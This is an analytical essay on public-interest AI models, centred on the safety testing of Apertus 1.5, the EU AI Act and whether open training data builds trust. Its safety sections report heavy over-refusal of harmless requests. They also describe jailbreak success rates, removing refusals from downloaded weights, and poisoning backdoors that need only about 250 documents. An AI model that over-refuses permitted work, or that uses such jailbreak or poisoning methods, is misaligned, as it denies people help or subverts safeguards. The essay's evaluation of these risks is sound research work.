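The essay distinguishes three meanings of "a CERN for AI". The first is a merger of the leading companies into a single project, combined with a pause in the race. The author would gladly support this but doesn't expect the companies' chief executives to agree. The second is a new laboratory that tries to catch up, which the author expects to stay two or three generations behind. The leading companies would carry on as before, so the new laboratory would add another developer without reducing the danger. The third is a research centre, which could discover useful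 things but couldn't make any company adopt them.

The proposal is to start with an international treaty that sets red lines, meaning things that no developer may do or build, and then create an inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that countries and companies respect them. Governments needn't settle every technical detail beforehand. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined all the thresholds, and set up its AI Office afterwards. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also became stricter over time.

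There is some political support to build on. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to define risks they would treat as intolerable, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have called for international oversight. But endorsing an inspectorate that doesn't exist yet commits a chief executive to little. The author also concedes that OpenAI's red line on self-improving AI is inadequate.

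The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, which preceded its blueprint, already rejected relying on regulation alone. Petropoulos and colleagues add that the EU finds it increasingly difficult to oversee industries based mostly elsewhere. Both sides have a point, and which is more convincing depends on why companies release unsafe systems. A law can make companies do safety work that they know how to do but skip to save time, but if nobody knows how to make a model safe, a law can only forbid it. Even to enforce a ban, inspectors need reliable tests to tell when a company has broken it. Regulators therefore need much of what supporters of shared inputs want to fund.

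Some people want both a laboratory and an inspectorate. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single international facility for training frontier models, with a separate agency to supervise how they are shared. Only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe practices could import enough chips to compete with the facility. This would answer the objection that companies would carry on as before, but governments would have to set up the laboratory and the inspectorate, the two most difficult tasks, at the same time.

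### Who ends up with the money

Some critics focus mainly on who gets paid. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) compares government spending on AI with earlier support for oil, coal and tobacco, where public money helped build powerful industries before anyone held them to account. Its examples of AI spending are Britain's £1 billion commitment to AI infrastructure, the EU's €200 billion InvestAI plan, and Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

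The comparison is loose, because a ministry that buys a service isn't necessarily subsidising the seller, and much of the InvestAI money isn't public. According to *Stop Funding National Champions, Fund Benchmarks*, 150 billion euros of it is a voluntary pledge by industry, and only about 7 billion is committed public money, most of which comes from an existing programme.

But the budget for a large laboratory does support the critics' argument. Leicht estimates that chips and data centres would cost 275 to 300 billion dollars and rented computers another 25 billion. That is at least 60% of the total, and a good part of it would go to Nvidia. Christoph notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been telling governments since February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. Huang may be right, but he has a financial interest in saying so, because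 Nvidia sells most of the chips that those countries would need.

Smaller projects depend on big firms too. Public AI, the non-profit that lets anyone use Apertus online, lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares how nine governments build AI infrastructure and counts dependence on corporations among the trade-offs. Paying a private supplier becomes a problem if the supplier can raise its price or withdraw and the public body has nowhere else to go. Otherwise it need not be one, since hospitals buy scanners from private firms and aren't considered captured.

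When an AI company is sold, its buyer can also gain the benefit of public money. Tan and colleagues cite Silo AI, Poro's co-developer, which used a public supercomputer before the American chip maker AMD bought it. The United States Studies Centre's *Why Australia shouldn't pursue sovereign AI* warns instead that a national AI firm might never become profitable and taxpayers would have to keep supporting it, as they do with some steelmakers.

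Datasets and benchmarks are less exposed to this because much of the money goes to doctors, linguists and other experts, though large companies still get to use the results for free. Regulation costs the public even less, although companies will pass some of their costs on to customers.

### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

1. Can public bodies test models well? Input funders and regulators both rely on competent public testers. Supporters of a public laboratory also need it to be honest about its own model.
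2. Does openness create trust? If people trust a model more because they can inspect its data, a public model offers something that a confidential audit of a company can't. If hardly anyone looks, it offers much less.
3. Is openly licensed data enough to train a capable model? If it is, one good public collection could support many lawful models. If it isn't, public developers will have to use material with a less certain legal status or accept weaker results.
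4. Does careful choice of training data make a model safer? A yes would make data a safety tool and not merely a raw material.
5. Do public results reach companies? Funding inputs does little for safety if companies ignore them. A public laboratory could at least serve its own users, and a regulator could make companies pay attention.
6. Can public bodies keep up? A laboratory near the frontier needs money and speed for years on end. Testers and regulators can manage with less, but they too have to hire people whom companies want, and to replace their tests as models improve.

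## Whether a public institution can test its own model for safety

The best evidence on this question comes from Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues describe in detail how they tested it before release, including tests that went badly and some that they never finished. A developer that tests its own model needs the skill to find problems and the willingness to act on them. Companies have a reason to be lenient, since a failed test can delay a product. A university has no product to sell, but concerns about its reputation, funder and launch date can also give it reasons to be lenient.

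### Why an open model's knowledge matters

Refusals are a real barrier when a company keeps a model on its own servers. Users can try to get past them with prompts, but they can't alter the model, and the company can ban those users or fix the weakness. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can train the refusals away, and the developer can't cut off their access or fix their copies.

One hypothetical model has learned how to make a dangerous chemical but refuses 99% of requests for the method. Another refuses only half of those requests but hasn't learned the method. The first might be acceptable on a company's server. Once people can download both, the second is much safer, because someone who removes its refusals still gets nothing useful.

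Xu and colleagues therefore judged Apertus 1.5 on both what it refuses and what it knows. Its refusals affect what ordinary users encounter, while its knowledge limits what a determined attacker could get out of it. They also don't average safety scores as they would performance scores. A model that is bad at geometry and good at history may deserve release on its average, but a single harm that is both serious and likely can block a release regardless of the other results.

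### Safety in post-training

During post-training, the team tried to make the models safe for ordinary use. Supervised fine-tuning used about 3.7 million examples, of which only about 16,000 (0.4%) were refusals or similar safety examples. Most of the safety training came later, in preference training and, for the 8B model, in the stage based on the Apertus charter.

While adjusting these later stages, the developers tracked the model's scores on three safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The developers didn't use the other safety benchmarks to guide training. This was good practice, because if developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on a test, a high score is weak evidence of how it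 will behave elsewhere.

Over-refusal is the main cost of this training. The team measured it with the hardest part of OR-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless. This table shows the share of those requests that the models refused after each stage:

| After this stage | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 24.7% |
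| Preference training | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Charter training | 81.5% | Not used |

Nearly all of the rise in the 8B model came from preference training. The charter stage added only 2.5 percentage points, so the published principles are probably not the main reason for the model's caution.

Xu and colleagues warn that some OR-Bench requests should be refused, so 81.5% isn't the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. But this is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Even if 30% of the requests were harmful and the model refused all of them, it would still be refusing 51.5 of the remaining 70 in every hundred, or about 74% of the harmless ones. The team also saw the model refuse harmless requests when testing by hand, and lists this among the model's limitations.

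If a model refuses too many requests, a nurse who asks which medicines are dangerous together may get no answer. Over-refusal can also undermine safety, because it gives people who mean no harm a reason to remove the refusals or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

An experiment with another public model suggests that developers can avoid much of this. Japan's National Institute of Informatics built LLM-jp-4 and, according to its project summary, *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, published the training corpus and recipes along with the weights. A team in a tuning competition, whose poster LLM-jp put online, then used reinforcement learning to make the 8-billion-parameter version resist manipulative prompts.

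At first the team rewarded the model only when a second model, trained to classify safety, rated its response safe. Fewer attacks succeeded, but over-refusal rose to 21.4%. The team then added a more general reward for response quality, so that refusing harmless questions lowered the model's reward. Over-refusal fell to 2.0%, and only 4.2% of attacks succeeded. These figures can't be compared directly with the Apertus ones, because the questions were different and the team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers. They do show that a developer's choice of rewards can change over-refusal about tenfold.

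The same team found that it could protect the model's general safety during this training by including examples from *AnswerCarefully*, a Japanese dataset of 1,800 items. *AnswerCarefully* (2025) reports that tuning models on the dataset made them safer without making them less useful. A public project can therefore improve its model's safety somewhat with a fairly small amount of well-chosen data.

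### What the benchmarks found

Xu and colleagues used two parts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, for their main test of refusals. Some items ask for the harmful thing directly, and others are jailbreaks that people wrote to get around a model's refusals, for example by wrapping the request in a story. The attack success rate is the share of items the model complies with.

The team ran HarmBench and WMDP on several models:

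| Model | Developer | HarmBench attack success | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | Swiss public institutions | 35.2% | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Swiss public institutions | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Swiss public institutions | 31.9% | 54.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public institutions | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Ai2 | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | 1.6% | 45.8% |
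| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 39.2% | 57.1% |

The newer 8B model complied with only 1.3% of the direct requests but with 31.5% of the human-written jailbreaks. Its overall rate of 26.5% implies that the test had about five jailbreaks for every direct request, since (1.3 + 5 × 31.5) ÷ 6 is about 26.5.

With equal numbers of each, the same model would have scored 16.4%. A developer could therefore make its model look better or worse just by changing the mix. Xu and colleagues report results for both parts, which show that the model nearly always refuses someone who asks plainly but often fails against someone who copies a known trick.

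That person can also try again. If each jailbreak had an independent 31.5% chance of working, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 85% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are harder to get through than others and so attempts aren't independent. But HarmBench uses a fixed set of published jailbreaks, and a skilled attacker could write new ones for this model.

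A model that refuses many harmless requests and still complies with many harmful ones may be reacting more to alarming words than to what the person is trying to do. It would then refuse an innocent question about poison but answer a dangerous one set inside an innocent-looking story. If so, making the model more cautious in general would do little for safety, and its developers would need to train it on harder distinctions between harmless and harmful requests.

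The best and worst results in the table both come from companies, and the public-interest models fall in between. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which is about the same size as the smaller Apertus model, resisted nearly all of these attacks. But HarmBench is public, so a developer could train on its questions, and outsiders can't search Alibaba's training data to rule that out. OLMo 3 7B, which did somewhat better than Apertus, is a fairer comparison.

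Apertus 1.5 also accepts images, so attackers can use pictures as well as text. On MM-SafetyBench, which tests such attacks, 38.0% of attempts succeeded against the 8B model and 28.5% against the 70B. The rates were 18.0% for Google's Gemma 4 12B, 25.1% for Ai2's Molmo2 8B and 52.1% for EuroVLM 9B. Xu and colleagues describe their results as normal for open-weight models of this size, which is fair, though the 8B model is towards the weaker end.

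Results on bias and offensive language were mixed. The 70B model scored 80.5% on BBQ, a bias test, up from 68.6% for its predecessor and the best of any model in the comparison. But both new models did worse than their predecessors on PolyGloToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic output in several languages. The toxicity score rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the 8B model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the 70B model, though these figures are still low.

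Confident mistakes can hurt people too, especially when they ask about health or law. On short factual questions, the 8B model made up an answer 71.5% of the time and the 70B model 59.6%. But the 8B model declined 87.1% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 27.0%. The team doesn't yet know how to reduce the remaining mistakes without increasing over-refusal.

### Limited capability as the main defence

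Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that they rely less on the model refusing than on it being unable to help much. This is unusually candid for a developer, and it is probably the right approach for a downloadable model, because an attacker can remove refusals but can't easily add knowledge and skill that the model lacks.

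However, the WMDP scores, which measure hazardous knowledge, give this defence little support. The 8B Apertus model scored 53.5%, higher than OLMo 3 7B or Qwen3.5 9B, and the 70B model was within half a point of Llama 3.3 70B. If Apertus is safe because its capabilities are limited, they must be limited compared with frontier models or with what an attacker would need, rather than with other open models of its size.

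WMDP is only a rough guide. A model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to lead someone through a long procedure. The team also notes that the test overlaps with general ability, so a better model will tend to score higher even if it hasn't been taught anything dangerous. For these reasons, the developers didn't try to lower the score and relied more on manual attempts to get dangerous help from the models.

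A stronger version of the argument is that Apertus adds little danger because attackers can already download more capable models. That is plausible for now. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leads, said at the release that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Either way, the defence gets weaker as the project's models become more capable. The team plans regular releases with growing capabilities, and both models already score about two points higher on WMDP than their predecessors. The defence would be almost useless for the near-frontier "capstone model" that Sieker and colleagues want. A public body that built such a model would have to keep the weights private or use some other protection, such as filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

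### The manual review and the outside testers

In the last stage, testers reviewed every release candidate by hand, and this review could block the release. They posed as users with innocent interests and tried to get harmful help over several conversations. For uses that only a malicious person would have, they also tested copies without refusal behaviour to see more directly what the models could do. The head of safety and security then made a recommendation, which went with the full results to whoever decided on the release.

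Three outside organisations had early access to the candidates, including the copies without refusals. Spiez Laboratory, part of Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, looked at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the federal defence department's technology office, assessed the overall risk. Orange Cyberdefense, a private security company, tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks.

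These testers have expertise that a university AI team probably lacks. Few companies could easily get a national weapons laboratory to examine a mid-sized model, so public status may be an advantage here. But Spiez Laboratory and the Cyber-Defence Campus belong to the same federal state that runs ETH Zurich and EPFL, so they are independent of the team but not of its main backer, which may want a national model to succeed.

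The weapons tests assumed a moderately skilled person working at home. The copies without refusals produced recipes that looked realistic, but the team found none was sufficient on its own and none added anything to what is already on the web. Neither version of the models gave useful military information. Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use for cyberattacks, and much less useful than other common open-weight models, partly because they were bad at following the strict output formats that automated attacks need.

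For sexual abuse, the team used a test built from real cases in Swiss Supreme Court rulings. Apertus 1.5 refused or failed to comply much more often than Apertus 1.0, and about as often as similar open models. The copies without refusals were no more helpful than similar copies of other models that people can already download.

The disinformation test is less convincing. The testers tried to generate social media profiles, posts and short articles in several less common languages, and counted it as a good sign that free online detectors could identify the text as machine-written. Most social media users don't run posts through a detector. A better test would measure whether readers believed the posts, or how much time the model saved the person writing them.

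### Five languages out of more than a thousand

The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian written in Cyrillic. They included Serbian because it is fairly widely used in Switzerland but has much less training text than the other languages. Most of the problems appeared in Serbian.

The models refused fewer weapons requests in Serbian, although the answers were no more useful. They consistently warned users in the other four languages, but not in Serbian, when a question assumed that harmful health advice was true. Except in Serbian, they also nearly always rejected a false suggestion that a real private person had been involved in a lawsuit.

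The team decided that neither the health result nor the lawsuit result should block the release, because Apertus still did better than other commonly used open-weight models. This comparison makes sense for weapons, where an attacker will choose the most helpful model available. It makes much less sense for health advice, because a Serbian speaker in Zurich who gets dangerous advice from Apertus isn't helped by the fact that another model would have been worse.

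Xu and colleagues deserve credit for looking for this weakness, which a team testing only in the four bigger languages would have missed. But the models were trained on text in more than a thousand languages, and the HarmBench and OR-Bench tests were only in English. Results from five languages don't show how the models behave in the rest. Many of those languages have less training text than Serbian, so the models' refusals in them may be weaker still, though the models may also write them too badly to help an attacker much.

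### What the tests left out

The largest omission is biological weapons. The team's manual tests did not cover making them because that requires special equipment, and they excluded nuclear weapons because the components are so hard to obtain. The team argues that such tests are important for frontier models but not a main concern for a medium-sized model. This assumes that an attacker would lack the equipment or components, which could be wrong if someone has access to a laboratory and lacks only the knowledge.

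WMDP does have questions on biology, and Spiez Laboratory's remit covered it. But Xu and colleagues don't publish separate findings from the laboratory, although they do for Orange Cyberdefense. Their summary of risks also marks the whole category of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as evaluated. A reader who saw only that summary would misjudge how much the team had tested by hand.

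The team also gave little attention to several everyday dangers. It prepared tests on suicide and self-harm but didn't report them because it couldn't be sure they measured the right thing. It didn't finish adding INTIMA, a benchmark of how models behave when people treat them as companions. It didn't test financial, legal or electoral advice specifically, and it didn't evaluate tasks in which a model uses software tools over many turns.

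Leaving out a result you don't trust is honest, but the danger remains. An ordinary user of a chat assistant is far more likely to ask about suicide than about chemical weapons, so for a model that governments and newsrooms are already adopting, the omitted results may well matter more than the missing weapons tests.

In a separate trial, outside testers found a fault that the team's own testing had missed. A month before the release, 15 organisations with about 50 engineers and experts checked whether the models were ready to use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced the fault, which made the 70B model ask a software tool for information and then invent the reply instead of waiting for it. The developers corrected the fault before release.

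### What EU law required

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this is still true after the changes of July 2026. A Swiss developer can therefore have duties under the Act even though Switzerland isn't in the EU.

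The amount of safety testing required under the Act depends mainly on how much computation was used to train the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which accompanies its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. Above 10²⁵ operations, it is also legally presumed to carry "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU market. Its developer must test it, including by deliberately attacking it, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

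A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how the weights should change. The 70B model had 15 trillion tokens in its first training, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus*, report, and about 2 trillion more for version 1.5. So the total is

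6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 70% of the threshold. The 8B model, with about 19 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 9 × 10²³. Both are general-purpose models, but neither is presumed to carry systemic risk. The Commission could still designate one if it found that its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, which seems unlikely for Apertus.

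Developers of free and open-source models also get some exemptions, unless the model carries systemic risk. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

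Under the general-purpose rules, the duty to test depends on systemic risk. Apertus did not have to undergo these safety tests, and a closed company model of the same size wouldn't have had to either. The exemptions for open-source models mostly concern paperwork.

The July 2026 amendments gave developers of high-risk systems more time, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that they didn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach those duties. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

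Most of the Apertus safety work was therefore voluntary. These rules didn't require the team to run HarmBench, invite a weapons laboratory or give anyone the power to block the release. The team also chose to publish a document under the EU's Code of Practice, although it covers only transparency and copyright. This is some evidence that a public institution will do safety work without being forced to. But nothing obliges the team to do it again for the next version, when it may have less money or time.

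Apertus could eventually reach the legal threshold, which counts all of a model's training so far. A 70B model would reach it after about 24 trillion tokens. Apertus would need four more rounds of training as large as the last one, or fewer with a bigger model, and being open source would then not exempt it.

### Other public models

OpenEuroLLM, by contrast, released its base model Prelude 9B before doing any safety training. In the release notice, it warns that the model has no refusal behaviour and that nobody should use it as a chatbot without further training and safeguards. Training Prelude took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is well below the threshold for compulsory testing.

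There are good reasons to release a base model early. Researchers can start work on it sooner, and a model that only continues text is a poor product. The warning should also stop most honest developers from putting it straight into an app. Apertus's developers also published base models, but after the safety review and together with the finished assistants.

A warning does not stop someone who wants to misuse the model, though. Prelude has no refusals to test, but testing for dangerous knowledge makes as much sense for a base model as for an assistant. OpenEuroLLM's announcement gives results for languages and general knowledge but none for safety. The additional danger is probably small, because similar models were already available, but a consortium that lists safety evaluation among its goals could have checked. The post-trained version, once it is out, will be a better test of the consortium's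 safety work.

Germany's Soofi S followed a similar order. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the base version came out while the assistant versions were still in testing. On its *Soofi* page, Fraunhofer IIS, one of the partners, lists safety among the areas in which it evaluates the model, alongside language, mathematics and coding. Outsiders need the scores and methods to judge how well the partners do this testing.

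Public status doesn't guarantee any particular standard of safety work. The Swiss team behind Apertus did much more before release than the law required, while OpenEuroLLM left safety training until later. A funder that wants every public model to get an Apertus-style review would have to make it a condition of the grant.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from outside examiners repeating the tests with questions the developers had never seen. Japan is planning something similar, a shared national benchmark for the safety of Japanese models, with working groups on subjects such as misuse, health care and AI agents (AIST, 2025, slides from October). The organisers plan to publish the training examples but keep the test questions secret inside a common platform. The national AI safety institute was to pay for the work from 2026, and the participants would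 be unpaid volunteers.

This would separate the people who build a model from the people who examine it, although the state would still pay for much of both. The EU could also use Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. If its examiners tested Apertus and found no serious danger that the Swiss review had missed, people would have much better grounds to trust such reviews. The examiners should also test company models of about the same size, because a public team might miss some dangers and still do better than company teams.

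A funder could also test how well the reviewers detect dangerous knowledge. Someone outside the project could take ten copies of a model and teach five of them a harmless stand-in, such as the method for making an invented compound. The reviewers would then have to say which copies had been taught it. Finding all five without wrongly flagging any others would be good evidence of skill. If they found only two, their failure to find anything dangerous in the real model would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

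It is harder to measure whether a public institution is willing to block the release of its own model. In each area where Xu and colleagues describe a release decision, they decided against blocking. Perhaps the models were safe enough, but outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release, because the team keeps its detailed criteria secret in case publishing them helps attackers. The team does helpfully provide its review on request. It could also give the criteria to an outside body before testing begins, so that someone could check afterwards that it had kept to them. The clearest evidence of willingness would be a model that a public institution had held back or weakened to its own disadvantage.

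Even good results for Apertus would apply only to models of roughly its strength. A public laboratory working near the frontier couldn't set biological weapons aside as the Swiss team did, and it couldn't assume that attackers could download a better model. It would need to show that its reviewers can find dangerous abilities in models that have them.

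## Whether full openness makes a model more trustworthy

Outsiders can download Apertus 1.5 along with its training data and code, so they don't have to rely entirely on the Swiss team's own tests. Whether that gives them good reason to trust the model depends on what they want to trust. Zingg and colleagues distinguish trust in the developer, in the model's output and in its capabilities. Openness helps most in checking whether the model is as capable as its benchmark scores suggest. It helps somewhat in checking whether the developer has described the training honestly, and very little in predicting whether the model will produce something harmful.

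### The comparison with open-source software

People who think open models are safer often borrow an argument from open-source software. Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1998) gave the classic version, that bugs become easy to find once enough people are reading the published source code. Users can also compile that code into a runnable program themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program they downloaded. If the two match, nobody has added anything to the download.

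Openness doesn't always make even ordinary software more secure. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their vulnerabilities, and reviewers overlooked the Heartbleed flaw in open code for years. They think the argument for openness is much weaker for language models than for software. All four work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities that developed Apertus, so the criticism doesn't come from a competing company.

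People generally can't rebuild a model the way they can recompile a program. Training costs too much for most people to repeat, and a second run with the same data and code would almost certainly produce slightly different weights.

Models are also hard to patch. A programmer can fix most security holes in ordinary software by changing a few lines, and an automatic update delivers the fix. Fine-tuning a model to remove a weakness is unreliable, and sometimes it only makes the weakness harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but expensive, and even a retrained model can produce something harmful because it generates new text. There is no established way to get a corrected version to everyone who runs a copy.

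Software patches work partly because users want them. A business with a vulnerable web server is usually the victim of a break-in, so it has a good reason to update. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack is not the victim and will keep the old version, so the public is no safer even if every well-meaning user updates.

People can't read a model's weights the way they read code. They can read the training data, but there is far too much to read in full, and nobody can reliably predict from it how the model will behave. This unpredictability also makes tampering with the data harder, because an attacker can't be sure what a model will learn from it.

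The problems with patching and misuse apply to any downloadable model. They are reasons for caution about releasing weights, but they don't settle whether a developer who has already released the weights should publish the data too. Publishing the data gives attackers some extra help, since they can see which languages the safety training covered least and study the developer's filters. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure how much this helps attackers.

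Tan and colleagues argue that outsiders need the training data to verify safety claims. Zingg and colleagues argue that the data often isn't enough, and both can be right. Tan and colleagues also warn that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research projects whose makers can't keep paying for safety work.

### Whether the weights came from the published data

Two training runs done honestly give different weights mainly because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

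Real computers round to many more digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums, and different chips add the numbers in different orders, so small differences accumulate. An outsider who retrained Apertus could therefore get different weights even if the developers had been honest. An outsider can instead repeat part of the training and check that the result is close. This might expose a developer who had used a very different dataset, but it could easily miss a few hundred extra documents.

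Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn solved this problem for a small model in *OPEN-1B* (2026). They wrote software that adds and rounds numbers identically on several kinds of computer, and they fixed the order of the training data and the way the software generates random numbers. Anyone can replay one of the model's 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware and compare the result with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the weights differs.

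The training ran for 27.8 days on 48 processors, so an auditor with one processor of the same kind would need about 3.7 years to replay it all. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. To rule out a small change, the volunteers would have to check nearly every step. A random check of 1% of the steps would catch a single altered step only 1% of the time. If the developer had altered 50 steps, the chance of catching at least one would still be only about 40%.

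The method also slowed training to about a fifth of the speed of standard software at the scale Gensyn used. Partly for this reason, the team used about a tenth as much text as Ai2 did for a similar model, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report about 1.5 million processor-hours for the main continued pretraining of the 70B Apertus model. At a fifth of the speed, this would take 7.5 million of the 9 million processor-hours the whole project received. Nobody knows whether the slowdown would be the same for such a large model, but if it were, a public project could hardly spare the processor time.

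Gensyn's library for doing the arithmetic is proprietary, even though the project is meant to spare people from trusting the developer. Even a complete audit would show only that the model learned from the published data, so the model would still pass if that data contained something harmful. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases.

Attested training would be much easier for users to check. The developer runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to tamper with. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the training code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced. A user can then compare these fingerprints with those of the published files, without repeating the training.

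According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have shown this to be practical only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Newer Nvidia processors may soon remove those limits, but users would still have to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody had found a way to break the protection. A Swiss citizen who already trusts ETH Zurich more than an American chip maker would therefore gain little, though someone abroad who suspects the Swiss government of interfering would gain more.

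Zingg and colleagues also suggest that a developer could commit to a dataset in advance by publishing its hash in a public, timestamped record. A public source of random numbers would later determine which documents to use and in what order. The developer couldn't swap documents after seeing the numbers. If the draw selected half of the dataset, a developer who wanted to train on 100 planted documents would have to plant about 200, and planting more would make them easier to find. But the commitment alone doesn't prove that the developer trained on the selected documents, so it would work better combined with attested training or a replay.

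Until one of these methods works for large models, users have to take the developer's word that the published data is what the model was trained on. Openness could plausibly still deter lies that the published files would expose, because the developer might get caught. For example, if a developer says it respected websites' opt-outs, anyone can search the corpus for pages from those websites. Openness is much less likely to deter a developer from using material and leaving it out of the release.

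### Searching for poisoned data

An honest developer can also publish a corpus that someone else has tampered with. Much training text comes from the web, where anyone can post a page in the hope that developers will collect it. Planting text to change how a model behaves is called poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

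Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

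The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the team measured it before any post-training. In a related experiment, a different backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a finished assistant dangerous. But when the team poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

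Finding so few documents by reading would be extremely hard. The training data for the largest OLMo 2 model contains about 3.2 billion documents, and a thousand people each reading 500 a day would need more than 17 years to read them all.

Software can scan the documents much faster, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a detector catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless ones. Someone would have to sort through about 3.2 million flagged documents, of which roughly one in 12,700 would be poisoned. A detector might do much better against crude poison, but a careful attacker would disguise the poison. Even if inspectors found poisoned documents, they might not be able to tell whether the developer had planted them or merely collected them from a stranger's website.

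Screening is harder still because a document's subject is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) studied cases in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. They identified patterns inside the models that helped cause this, then searched a million web documents from an open corpus for text associated with those patterns. They found many stories about villains and domination.

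Fine-tuning on the sinister stories didn't reliably turn models bad, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses based on the same content did. The form or wording of the text apparently mattered as well as its subject. A filter that removed sinister stories could therefore discard a lot of harmless fiction, and an inspector who found such stories in a corpus couldn't conclude that they had done any damage.

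Vetter and colleagues could run this search only because someone had published a pretraining corpus. Open data is valuable for studying how poisoning and misalignment work. But if a safety check of a particular model's training data finds no problems, that is only weak evidence that the data has none.

### Searching for leaked test questions

Inspectors do much better when they know exactly what to look for, such as the questions from a public benchmark. Suppose a model gets 800 out of 1,000 questions right, or 80%. An outsider searches the training data and finds 200 of the questions there. If the model got all 200 of those right, it answered 600 of the remaining 800 correctly, so its score on questions it hadn't seen is 75%. With a closed corpus, nobody outside the company could make this correction. A simple search will miss reworded or translated questions, and it works only if the published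 corpus is the one the model was trained on. But it can expose careless developers, who are probably more common than dishonest ones.

Open weights also increase trust, because people who download them know that the model they use is the one they tested. This benefit doesn't require open training data.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Users can also search the training data for the words in a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Ai2 that compares an answer from its OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training text and highlights passages in the answer that appear there word for word.

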